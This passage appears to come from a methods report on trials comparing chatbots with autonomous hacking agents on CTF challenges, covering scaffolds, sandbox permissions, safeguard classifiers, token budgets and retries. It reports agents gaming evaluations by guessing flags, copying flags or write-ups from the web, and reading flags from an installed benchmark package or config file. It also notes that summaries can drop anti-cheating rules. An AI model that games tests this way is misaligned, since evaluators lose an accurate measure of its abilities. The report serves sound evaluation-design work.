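Perhaps the biggest difference is between a scaffold that works and one that fails. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions they all answered. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that released coding scaffolds were nearly interchangeable on coding tasks for two of its three models. Large drops in performance tend to appear when researchers strip a scaffold down, use a general one for specialised work or pair a scaffold with a model that handles it badly.

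For a hacking study, this suggests planning for a large scaffold effect. CTF challenges are long and all-or-nothing, and researchers usually choose ones that are neither trivial nor impossible. Under each of these conditions, the scaffold can affect the results.

### One scaffold, the best scaffold or several

Using one common scaffold is the simplest choice. If two models run in the same software, the software alone can't explain a difference between their scores. In a trial with only one model, a common scaffold also gives "the agent arm" a definite meaning. However, the scaffold may suit one model better than another. Zhang and colleagues mention a scaffold that developers had tuned around one model and that lowered another model's score.

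A mismatch between a model and its scaffold often causes runs to crash, send calls in the wrong format or end without an answer. *When Agents Fail* measures this with a valid completion rate, the share of attempts that end normally and leave something to grade, correct or not. If one model completes 95% of its runs and another 60%, their scores partly reflect how well each works with the scaffold.

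A common scaffold can also hide differences in ability by doing too much of the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models returned exactly the same data. When the researchers left those jobs to the models, scores against the correct answers ranged from 0 to 1. Identical results from models of very different ability therefore suggest that the scaffold is producing them. Similarly, if a scaffold runs through a standard list of attacks before a human participant types anything, novices and experts may look equally capable.

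Giving each model its best scaffold makes more sense when the question is what an attacker could achieve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that commercial models perform best in their own developers' scaffolds. For their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in the developers' own scaffolds and reported each score as belonging to the whole system. A difference between two such systems reflects both model and scaffold, so it can't be credited to the model alone.

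Choosing the scaffold with the highest score also tends to overstate its performance. Suppose four scaffolds are equally good and researchers measure each with an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 5 points too high. Researchers should therefore choose the scaffold on one set of challenges and measure its performance on another. If the winner loses its lead on the new set, the first result was probably luck. A winning scaffold that had more permissions or a larger budget than its rivals may have won for that reason.

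Of these options, only using several scaffolds as a factor in the design shows how much the result depends on the choice of scaffold. Researchers could randomly assign people in the agent arm to two or three scaffolds, and report both the average result and the result for each scaffold. Adding more challenges is no substitute. Hardy and colleagues show that on Online-Mind2Web, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few scaffolds.

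This option can fail if the scaffolds are nearly the same, or if one is broken and drags down the average. A feature may also never be used. Wang and colleagues, who built a scaffold in which they could switch off summarising, planning or the direct listing of tools one at a time, point out that a summariser has no effect unless the record grows long enough to trigger it. An experiment with short challenges could therefore wrongly suggest that context handling doesn't matter.

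Using several scaffolds also requires more participants, which most human studies can't afford. It is cheaper to have agents attempt practice challenges alone in three or four scaffolds before recruiting anyone. Model fees for the three-by-three coding experiment came to about $216. If agents perform similarly in each scaffold, researchers can use one common scaffold in the trial with some confidence. If not, they can still use one, but they should report the range from the practice runs next to the main result. The scaffolds may rank differently once people are involved, since a person can help an agent that would have got stuck alone.

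After choosing a scaffold, researchers should turn off automatic updates and save the exact version and settings. Zhang and colleagues propose a standard disclosure card for this. Researchers should also test the scaffold on every challenge machine. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds wouldn't install on some machines until the researchers patched them. Those two also used a different version of a program than the grading software did. The mismatch crashed the grader in 13 attempts, which all counted as failures.

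## Setting shell, network and safeguard permissions

If chat participants have a laptop with a terminal and a browser, both arms have tools and differ in who operates them. If researchers lock the laptop so that it shows only a chat window and a box for submitting the flag, only the agent arm has a shell. Either trial could be called "chat against agent," but the gap between the arms will probably be much larger in the second.

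### Who holds each permission

*D-CIPHER* (2025) gives an unusually clear list of what its hacking agent, also called D-CIPHER, may do. The agent can run shell commands, create files, turn a compiled program back into readable code, submit a flag and give up. It works in a Linux container with access to the challenge server, and to the internet for installing packages. Its developers chose not to give it tools for interactive programs, which stay open and wait for the next instruction. The table compares D-CIPHER working alone with two arms that a human study might have.

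| Permission | Chat participant with a laptop | Supervised agent, participant with a laptop | D-CIPHER alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Person | Both | AI |
| Interactive programs, such as a debugger | Person | Person, or both if the scaffold supports them | Neither |
| Outbound network | Person | Both | AI |
| Package installation | Person | Both | AI |
| Reading and editing files | Person | Both | AI |
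| Web search | Person, or both if the chatbot can search | Person, or both | Neither |
| Flag submission | Person | Person or AI, depending on the rules | AI |

Researchers can fill in a table like this for their own study before recruiting anyone. To estimate the effect of the interface, they need each permission in the table to be available in both arms or in neither. The easiest way to do this is to give chat participants a machine with the same software, files and network rules as the agent's sandbox.

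Studies also need a rule for flag submission, because an agent can submit guesses faster than a person can type them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviewed its own logs in late 2025 for signs of cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF challenges, every model in the review had tried to guess a flag at least once. None of the guesses was right, but guessing might work in a study with short or predictable flags. Setting the same limit on wrong submissions in both arms addresses this problem.

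### Removing a tool without removing the ability

The table lists D-CIPHER as having no web search, but an agent with an internet connection can fetch a web page with a shell command. The same problem affected an experiment that tried to measure each tool's contribution.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by a network of government AI institutes. For the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on the 79 easier tasks of the InterCode benchmark. Each agent had ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In one variation the researchers removed the tools for running shell commands, and in another the tool for running Python scripts.

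Removing a tool lowered success rates only slightly. Model E's rate fell most without the shell tools, while for Model F it made little difference which tool was missing. A statistical model fitted to all the variations in the exercise found no significant effect from removing either one. Success rates on Cybench could not fall far, since the models succeeded in only about 10% and 8% of attempts with their normal prompts and tools.

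The agents coped because the researchers removed the tools from the scaffold's list but left Python and the shell installed on the machine. Python has standard modules that run shell commands, and the shell can start Python, so an agent with either tool could do the work of both. The agents also switched to other tools. Without the shell tools, Model F used its text editor nearly twice as often and Model E seven times as often.

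The result therefore shows how well agents manage without a convenient tool. It doesn't estimate the effect of shell access, because no agent in the experiment lost it. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the machine itself. Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python or blocking shell commands from inside Python. Before a trial, researchers should also check that the restriction works by trying the forbidden action with each remaining tool.

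The workarounds used more tokens. On InterCode, according to Seah and colleagues, removing the Python tool raised Model E's use by 604 million tokens, or 13 times, and Model F's by 372 million, or 120 times. The second multiple can't be right if it refers to all tokens. It implies that Model F's 790 normal attempts used about 3 million tokens in total, yet about 4% of its InterCode attempts reached the token limit, and two of those alone would have used 5 million. The increase is believable, but I would not rely on its reported size.

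The prompts still listed the missing tools as available, and the agents sometimes tried to call them, so some of the extra tokens may have come from the false instruction rather than the missing tool. A cleaner test would change the prompt to match the available tools.

Interactive tools may be harder to replace. Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues built an agent called EnIGMA around them. Their ablation, a test that removes a component to measure its effect, supported the claim in their 2025 paper's title that such tools "substantially assist" agents in finding vulnerabilities. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists some of EnIGMA's commands. One sets a debugger breakpoint, which pauses a program at a chosen line, and others open a connection to a server and send it text one line at a time. A tool that runs one command and waits for it to finish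 can't easily support this kind of interaction.

Even so, agents without interactive tools can sometimes work around the lack of them. In a log printed in *CTFusion*, D-CIPHER solved a challenge by writing a short Python script that connected to the server, waited for its prompt and sent the answer. On 180 older challenges, EnIGMA solved 16.3% and D-CIPHER 12.6%, and EnIGMA was ahead with all three models. EnIGMA's interactive tools may not account for the whole difference, because D-CIPHER also divides its work among several agents.

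In a trial comparing chat with agents, the lack of a debugger tool handicaps only the agent arm, since a chat participant can open a debugger and read the screen. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* warns that offering the tool doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so researchers should log tool calls.

### Published solutions on the network

Adding web search nearly doubled one agent's score, and published answers could explain the entire gain. *CTFusion* compared D-CIPHER with a version with a search tool on the same 180 challenges, all from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Across three models, the total rose from 68 of a possible 540 solves (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%).

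The researchers counted 71 cases of cheating in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from a website or other outside source, and in 8 it followed a published write-up. The 71 cases outnumber the 62 additional solves. However, the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway, so search may also have helped it in legitimate ways. The score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from cheating and how much from legitimate search.

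The search version also had a prompt that had the agent start every challenge with a web search. Since D-CIPHER's original container could already reach the internet, the new tool and prompt may have mattered more than the network connection.

CAISI found far less of this behaviour. Models succeeded by using flags or walkthroughs they found online in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Only two of the models it reviewed, o3 and GPT-5, had succeeded this way, and they used ordinary shell and Python tools. The rate was probably lower because the models were not prompted to search first, and because the models and challenges were different. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), which covers newer models, reports that every model UK AISI tested attempted to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Searching online for solutions was a common method. UK AISI reviews transcripts by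 hand before it publishes capability results.

Chat participants with a browser can find the same write-ups, but they may consider looking up the answer cheating, while an agent may do it because it is the quickest route to the flag. Both arms therefore need the same written rules. CAISI discovered that it had never told models in its Cybench prompts not to look up flags. On another benchmark, its rules were broad enough to forbid downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do.

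Blocking the network only partly prevents answers from leaking. A model may reproduce write-ups from its training data, and the sandbox can contain answers. CAISI's agents, for example, found one Cybench flag in a configuration file. New, unpublished challenges are a better solution because participants and agents can search freely without finding the answer. In *CTFusion*, the average success rate was 6.3% on live competitions and 14.4% on older challenges, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

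### Sandboxes that hold the agent back

An agent without a network connection may also lose abilities that any attacker would have. In CAISI's logs, agents used the internet mostly to install software, but also to read documentation and to use FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography challenges. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in hacking tests it allows package installation and access to a list of approved websites.

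Installing packages can expose answers. In *CTFusion*, one agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained every flag, and read the one it needed. A fixed set of approved packages is safer than access to the whole public repository, as long as it includes what a reasonable attacker would install.

The joint testing exercise shows how a restriction can make an agent fail a task. Both agents failed one InterCode task in all ten attempts. In the case that Seah and colleagues examined, the agent had tried to download a file, but the sandbox couldn't find the website's address. The researchers then opened the file in an ordinary browser. A chat participant with a laptop could have done the same, and the success would have counted for the chat arm even though it came from web access rather than the chatbot.

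The problem affected more than one task. A keyword search found signs of faults in the environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Those faults didn't necessarily cause the failures, since other approaches were often available. An automated scan also found failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the agents usually failed, but in few of the easier ones. The sandbox may have been the main reason some of the tasks were hard.

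UK AISI has often gone to the other extreme. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. Whatever access researchers choose, they need to monitor agents while they run and confine them to systems the researchers have permission to test.

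Matching the network rules across groups matters more than making them as permissive as possible when a trial tests the effect of the interface. However, results from a restricted sandbox probably underestimate total danger. Researchers can check how much the restriction matters by running the agent alone on unpublished practice challenges, with and without open network access. If the difference is small, the restricted version is easier to defend in the trial.

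### Safeguards as a permission

Safeguards, which are part of p in the notation above, can make the same model look almost useless or extremely good at hacking.

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small group of approved organisations. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hacking tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests, the classifiers prevented it from making any progress.

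In normal use, when safeguards flagged a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share would presumably be much higher in a hacking study. Participants assigned to Fable 5 could therefore get many of their answers from Opus 4.8. The safeguard setting would then have changed which model answered, so a trial that fixed only the product's name wouldn't have held the model constant.

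Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions, with one model behind both products. For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic offers verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer interruptions. How customers apply depends on how they access the model, and Anthropic limits individual applicants to the level meant for defensive work.

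The interface can therefore determine which safeguards apply. Ordinary chatbot accounts have the standard filters. In the coding agent Cursor, approved groups can run certain Claude models with the hacking safeguards off, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. UK AISI has research access without the developers' classifiers. If chat participants use their own accounts while the agent runs under a laboratory's approved access, the two arms will have different safeguards even if the model is the same. Cursor also can't apply its usual privacy settings to these models, so researchers would need to explain this when asking participants for consent.

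Safeguards also change over time. Fable 5 returned from a suspension on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier but the same product name (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Paskov and colleagues list changing safety filters as a threat to intervention fidelity, which means that participants receive the planned treatment. Researchers can detect such changes by sending the same small set of test requests through both interfaces every day and recording which ones the filters block.

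Identical filters can also affect the arms differently when their sessions differ in length. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were having harmless follow-up messages blocked because of something earlier in the session, and had to start over. Such a block would lose more work in an agent's single long session than in one of a chat participant's several short conversations.

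### Matching safeguards, removing them or reporting both

A difference in safeguards can look like an effect of the interface. Suppose a study has 20 equally difficult challenges, and the chatbot's filter blocks all help with 8 of them while the agent's filter blocks none. Participants in both arms solve half of the challenges the AI helps with and none of the others. The chat arm then solves 6 of 20 (30%) and the agent arm solves 10 (50%), a 20-point gap caused entirely by the filters.

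Dropping the blocked challenges from the chat arm alone could bias the comparison. Filters are likely to block the most openly offensive challenges, which may also be the hardest, so the chat arm would be left with an easier set. Researchers could drop the same challenges from both arms, but the results would then not cover them.

Giving the chat and agent arms the same safeguards avoids this confound and suits a study meant to inform the release of a product with those safeguards. The most reliable method is to build a simple chat window on the same programming interface that the agent uses, and to record every refusal and every answer from a substitute model. The main risk is that strong filters push scores in both arms close to zero, so that the trial finds no difference between chat and agent even if there would be a large one without the filters.

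With the provider's permission, researchers can instead remove the safeguards from both arms. This comes closer to measuring what the interface adds to the model's underlying ability, and it is relevant to attackers who use models without these safeguards, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do. Researchers still have to count refusals, because a model may still refuse some requests because of its training, even with the classifier switched off.

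Reporting results with and without safeguards shows whether safeguards reduce the agent's advantage or lower both scores equally. This requires four groups of participants, which few studies can fund. A cheaper design tests people under matched safeguards and runs the agent alone with and without safeguards. The agent-only runs can't show how much safeguards would hinder a chat user, but they show how much the agent's own score depends on them.

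Providers sometimes approve reduced safeguards for their API but not for their consumer chatbot. Researchers who want reduced safeguards should then run both the chatbot and agent arms through the API, even though this makes the chatbot arm less like the product people use at home.

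## Matching token budgets, retries and time limits

Two study arms can have the same model, permissions and safeguards and still differ greatly in how much work the AI does on each challenge. A chat session moves only as fast as the participant reads and types, but an agent runs without waiting for human input, and software can restart it when it gets stuck.

Most of the tokens processed in a long session are repeats, because the model processes the whole conversation again with every new message. Evaluators often count all of these tokens. If each exchange adds 2,000 tokens, fifty exchanges produce 100,000 tokens of text, but the model processes about 2.6 million. At two minutes per exchange, the conversation takes the participant 100 minutes. Using 50 million tokens this way would take about 20 such conversations and 33 hours.

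A reported token budget can vary more than thirtyfold depending on whether it includes cached tokens. Providers keep a temporary copy, or cache, of text that a model has recently read, which makes rereading it cheaper. In one agent session that Liu, Mang and colleagues ran for *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), only about 3 million of the 100 million tokens came from outside the cache. Budgets reported as 3 million tokens in one study and 100 million in another may therefore have allowed the same amount of work.

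### AISI's tests with larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests, run with the AI security company Irregular, of how token budgets affect hacking agents. Before late 2025, agents rarely benefited from a larger budget, because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, agents solved roughly another 8% of the tasks. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

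*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's results on 71 CTFs covering skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI used a simple scaffold that summarised older text when the context grew too long. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for this was low: a gain of at least 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling of the token budget.

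AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, on a 32-step corporate network and a 7-step industrial control system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the corporate network with 10 million tokens, so a relative gain of 59% would mean about six more steps.

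Despite these results, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for estimating time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon, and a fixed limit makes models comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. By May 2026, the limit was no longer low enough to calculate horizons for the best models. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt.

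In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite in May took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. A study that compares an old chatbot with a new agent could therefore find a much larger gap at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, even if both arms have the same limit. But AISI's agents worked alone, so its results don't show how much a chat participant would gain from a higher limit.

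### Larger budgets, repeated submission and compaction

McFadyen and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment on tasks other than hacking. They gave six models larger budgets, allowed up to 999 answers per run, and used compaction, which replaces older text with a summary written by the model. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was right, while in the rest it learned only that the answer had been submitted.

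The table shows average gains in percentage points. The last column compares ten short runs with one long run that uses the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Larger budget | Repeated submission | Ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
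| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Repeated submissions use up tokens, so the gains overlap, and adding the columns would count some of them twice. The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting point. For TerminalBench, it is the gain from raising the budget from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

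Telling the agent whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench, probably the closest of the five benchmarks to hacking, repeated submission added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without it, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. AISI's CTF agents always received feedback, so the CTF data can't show how much feedback helps in hacking.

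The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because every run used it. The gains in the first column come from a larger budget with compaction switched on. Without compaction, an agent that can read 200,000 tokens at once would eventually have to stop or drop old text. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, this would happen after it had used about 10 million tokens, well short of the 50 million AISI allowed on its CTFs.

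Two other experiments isolate compaction, and their results seem to differ widely on how much it matters. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. It interrupted a successful run, had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. In some failed runs, information had been lost and the agent repeated earlier work until the budget ran out. In others, the summary had stated a guess as fact and the agent stopped too soon.

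These figures probably exaggerate the harm in ordinary use. After the interruption, the agent was allowed only as many actions as the original successful run had needed, so it had no spare actions for recovering lost information. Compressing the text to a tenth is also severe, and an agent that solves a task three times in a row would sometimes fail on a fourth try anyway.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, kept the scaffold fixed and varied the token count that triggered compaction (summarising the context) from 160,000 to 380,000. Scores barely changed for two models that can read a million tokens at once. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers when compaction came earliest and about 0.60 when it came at 260,000 tokens or later. That comparison used only three papers,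 with two runs of each.

The effect of an interruption depends largely on where the agent's progress is stored. An agent writing software can reread its files if a summary leaves something out. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents did better when the interruption came late in the run, whereas agents searching the web did worse because their findings existed only in the conversation. Hacking involves both situations, since a half-written exploit stays on disk but the record of which passwords the agent has tried may exist only in the conversation.

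Compaction can also delete the rules of a trial. In one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and by the tenth about two were missing. A hacking agent could lose an instruction not to look up published solutions, or not to attack machines outside the exercise, while a chat participant still has the rules on a sheet of paper. The scaffold should restore the original rules after every summary.

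### What retries add

If an agent has a probability p of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 20%, all five of five tries fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the agent succeeds 67% of the time.

But an average score of 20% could also mean that the agent always solves one challenge in five and never solves the others. Five tries then produce the same 20% as one. If the agent has a 40% chance on half of the challenges and no chance on the rest, five tries raise the score from 20% to 46%. Applying the formula to the average score assumes that all the challenges are equally hard for the agent, and it overstates how much retries help when they aren't.

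Researchers therefore need a success rate for each challenge, which takes repeated runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving a challenge will fail all five about a third of the time, making the challenge look impossible.

Flag checking makes retries valuable because the competition server rejects wrong flags and a single right one is enough. Without that check, someone would have to pick the right answer out of five, and picking at random would bring the score back to 20%. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was right, although the agent had no way to identify which one. When they scored only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

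Real attackers often have something like a flag check, since they can see whether a stolen password works. However, a failed attempt can crash the target or alert its defenders. Failed attempts in a CTF usually have no such consequences, so a success rate based on five tries may overstate the chance of breaking into a defended system.

A person's retries are rarely independent, because people remember their earlier attempts, while a restarted agent usually starts with no memory of them. Liu and colleagues compared continuing a session with starting afresh and keeping the best result, using 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes and speeding up code. Agents that continued improved faster at first than they would have by restarting, but more slowly as their sessions grew towards 100 million tokens.

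On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens produced a better solution than a single long session about 82% of the time, according to Liu and colleagues' ratings. The three sessions also did better than ten shorter ones. An agent arm with one long attempt can therefore look weaker than an arm with the same token budget and a few restarts.

By contrast, the progress of leading human contestants accelerated during programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days. In the one contest where Liu and colleagues compared people and agents by elapsed time, the agents levelled off within a day and the top ten people overtook them over the following days. These people were among the best contestants in the world and were working on optimisation problems, so novices in a one-day hacking trial may not improve in the same way. Still, a short trial could favour agents more than a long one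 would.

### Five ways to match the arms

A study designer could match the two arms on tokens, attempts, elapsed time, human working time or dollars. An invented example shows how much the choice matters.

A chat participant works on a challenge for an hour, uses 1 million tokens and has a 20% chance of solving it. A participant with an agent spends ten minutes setting it up and checking on it. In an hour, the agent makes five independent attempts, each using 4 million tokens and having a 20% chance of success. Tokens cost $0.50 per million, and participants earn $30 an hour. The chat participant's hour costs $30.50, and the agent's hour costs $15.

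| What the arms have in common | Agent's allowance | Chat success | Agent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (1 million) | a quarter of one attempt | 20% | under 20% |
| Attempts (one) | 1 attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Elapsed time (one hour) | 5 attempts | 20% | 67% |
| Money, including wages (about $30) | 10 attempts | 20% | 89% |
| Human time (one hour) | 30 attempts | 20% | 99.9% |

The same agent looks worse than the chatbot, equal to it, or almost infallible. The last two figures depend heavily on assuming that each try is independent, and would be much lower if the agent could never solve some of the challenges.

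Matching token budgets keeps the AI's workload equal, but it can stop an agent partway through an attempt. It works best for comparing two agents on the same model, with the same rule for counting cached text.

Money is closer to what limits an attacker, and token costs can be small. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) matched agents by money on the Cybench challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues put the average cost per solved challenge at $1.03 under the lower cap, and the cost of each additional solve gained by raising the cap at about $4.60.

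A shared spending cap doesn't guarantee similar spending. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and so spent very little. It had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, but solved only 9.4% of the challenges. Equal spending can also hide large differences between models. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many small teams of agents running a modest model beat a frontier model on half of 12 tasks at equal cost.

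Making an agent cheaper to run can make it slower. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), reducing the text an agent kept in its context to about 50,000 tokens cut costs by up to two-thirds with no measurable loss of accuracy. But the agent had to reread files, and tasks took up to twice as long.

Elapsed time is the easiest measure to match in a human trial, because everyone can attend the same session. RAND's trial, for example, had an eight-hour limit. Matching elapsed time also suits questions about attackers who have to act before a defender fixes a flaw. The result depends on how quickly the provider's servers respond and how many agents a participant may run at once, so researchers should hold the number of agents constant.

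Human time matters more if attackers are short of people. It is hard to record, since a participant may watch the agent closely, read something else or work on another challenge while the agent runs. Attempts are easy to count for an agent but ambiguous for a person, who may open a new conversation without changing approach. Researchers should also distinguish attempts from flag submissions, because an agent can submit several flags in one attempt.

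To estimate the effect of the interface, it is usually best to give both arms the same session length and the same token cap. Researchers should set the cap high enough that agents rarely reach it, and log the other measures. If chat participants then use 1 million tokens and agents use 20 million, that difference is part of the interface's effect.

Researchers shouldn't correct for this difference afterwards by comparing chat participants with only those agent users who used equally few tokens. An agent that uses few tokens has often found the flag quickly, so the comparison would select the agent's easiest successes. Cutting off every agent run at 1 million tokens avoids this problem because it treats successful and failed runs alike.

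### Success as a curve over budget

Researchers can report results at many token budgets instead of choosing one. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it submitted its first correct flag. The success rate at a given budget is the share of all runs that had succeeded within it. One set of long runs is enough to plot success rate against token budget, and researchers can use the same logs to plot it against money, elapsed time and human time.

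A curve can show that the better method depends on the budget. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), an older model worked on 15 hard coding tasks in several ways. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80.0% by making independent attempts and keeping the best, and 57.8% by revising a single solution in response to feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 77.8% with independent attempts and 93.3% with revision. Chat and agent curves could also cross, in which case the arm that did better in a single-budget study would depend on the budget used.

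The low-budget part of the curve is reliable only if a smaller budget wouldn't have changed the agent's behaviour. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the spending cap, so the agents couldn't plan around it. Human participants, however, know when a session ends. Someone with eight hours may spend the first hour reading, whereas someone with only one hour would start attacking at once. The eight-hour participant's progress after an hour is therefore a poor estimate of what people could do in a one-hour trial.

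If an agent's success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is only a lower limit on what the agent can do. If the rate levels off, the model may have reached its limit, or the agent may have stopped early or started repeating itself. Recording why each run ended helps distinguish these cases. Researchers should also publish success rates for individual challenges, because the average can rise when the agent solves new challenges or when it solves the same ones more reliably.

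The curve also can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. AISI says that it can't do this precisely for its own results. It concludes that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, because newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, but the scaffold could still contribute a lot. Measuring both contributions would require a grid of models and scaffolds, like those described earlier, with a curve for each combination.

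## Matching the effort spent on getting good performance

Two arms with the same model, permissions and budget can still perform very differently if someone puts much more work into elicitation in one of them. With the budget fixed, that work is mostly writing good prompts, tuning the scaffold's instructions and learning how to work with the AI.

In the chat arm, the participant does nearly all of this during the trial. A novice has to discover what to tell the model about a challenge, when to ask for a plan and what to do when an answer is wrong. In the agent arm, engineers have usually done much of the work beforehand. One competitor described in Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) spent 17 hours designing a hacking agent, including repeated changes to its prompts. Most of those changes were meant to stop the model from guessing flags,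 make it inspect each challenge before choosing a strategy, or steer it towards tools that models handle well. A novice using the agent would benefit from that work without knowing about it.

### The bias from unequal effort

An arm's attainable rate is the success rate it could reach with better elicitation. Its elicitation gap is the attainable rate minus the rate that researchers measure. Subtracting the chat arm's measured rate from the agent arm's gives

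measured agent advantage = (attainable agent rate − agent gap) − (attainable chat rate − chat gap)

= attainable agent advantage + chat gap − agent gap.

In an invented example, chat users could solve 60% of the challenges and agent users 70%, so the agent's attainable advantage is 10 points. But the chat users have had no training and solve only 40%, while engineers have tuned the agent well and its users solve 68%. The measured advantage is therefore 28 points, nearly three times the attainable one.

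The attainable rates are the same in every row of this table:

| | Chat, attainable | Chat, measured | Agent, attainable | Agent, measured | Measured agent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained chat users, well-tuned scaffold | 60% | 40% | 70% | 68% | 28 points |
| Expert chat users, poor scaffold | 60% | 58% | 70% | 45% | −13 points |
| Equal gaps | 60% | 45% | 70% | 55% | 10 points |

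If experts use the chatbot while the agent runs on a poor scaffold, the agent looks worse than the chatbot even though it could do better. This bias disappears when both systems fall short of their best performance by the same amount, even if that amount is large.

Unequal effort also distorts the uplift measured in each arm. If a control group without AI solves 25%, the untrained chat users appear to gain 15 points from the chatbot, although they could gain 35. The agent appears to add 43 points, close to the 45 it could add. A reader might therefore restrict the agent but not the chatbot, even though better-prepared chat users would get most of the same help.

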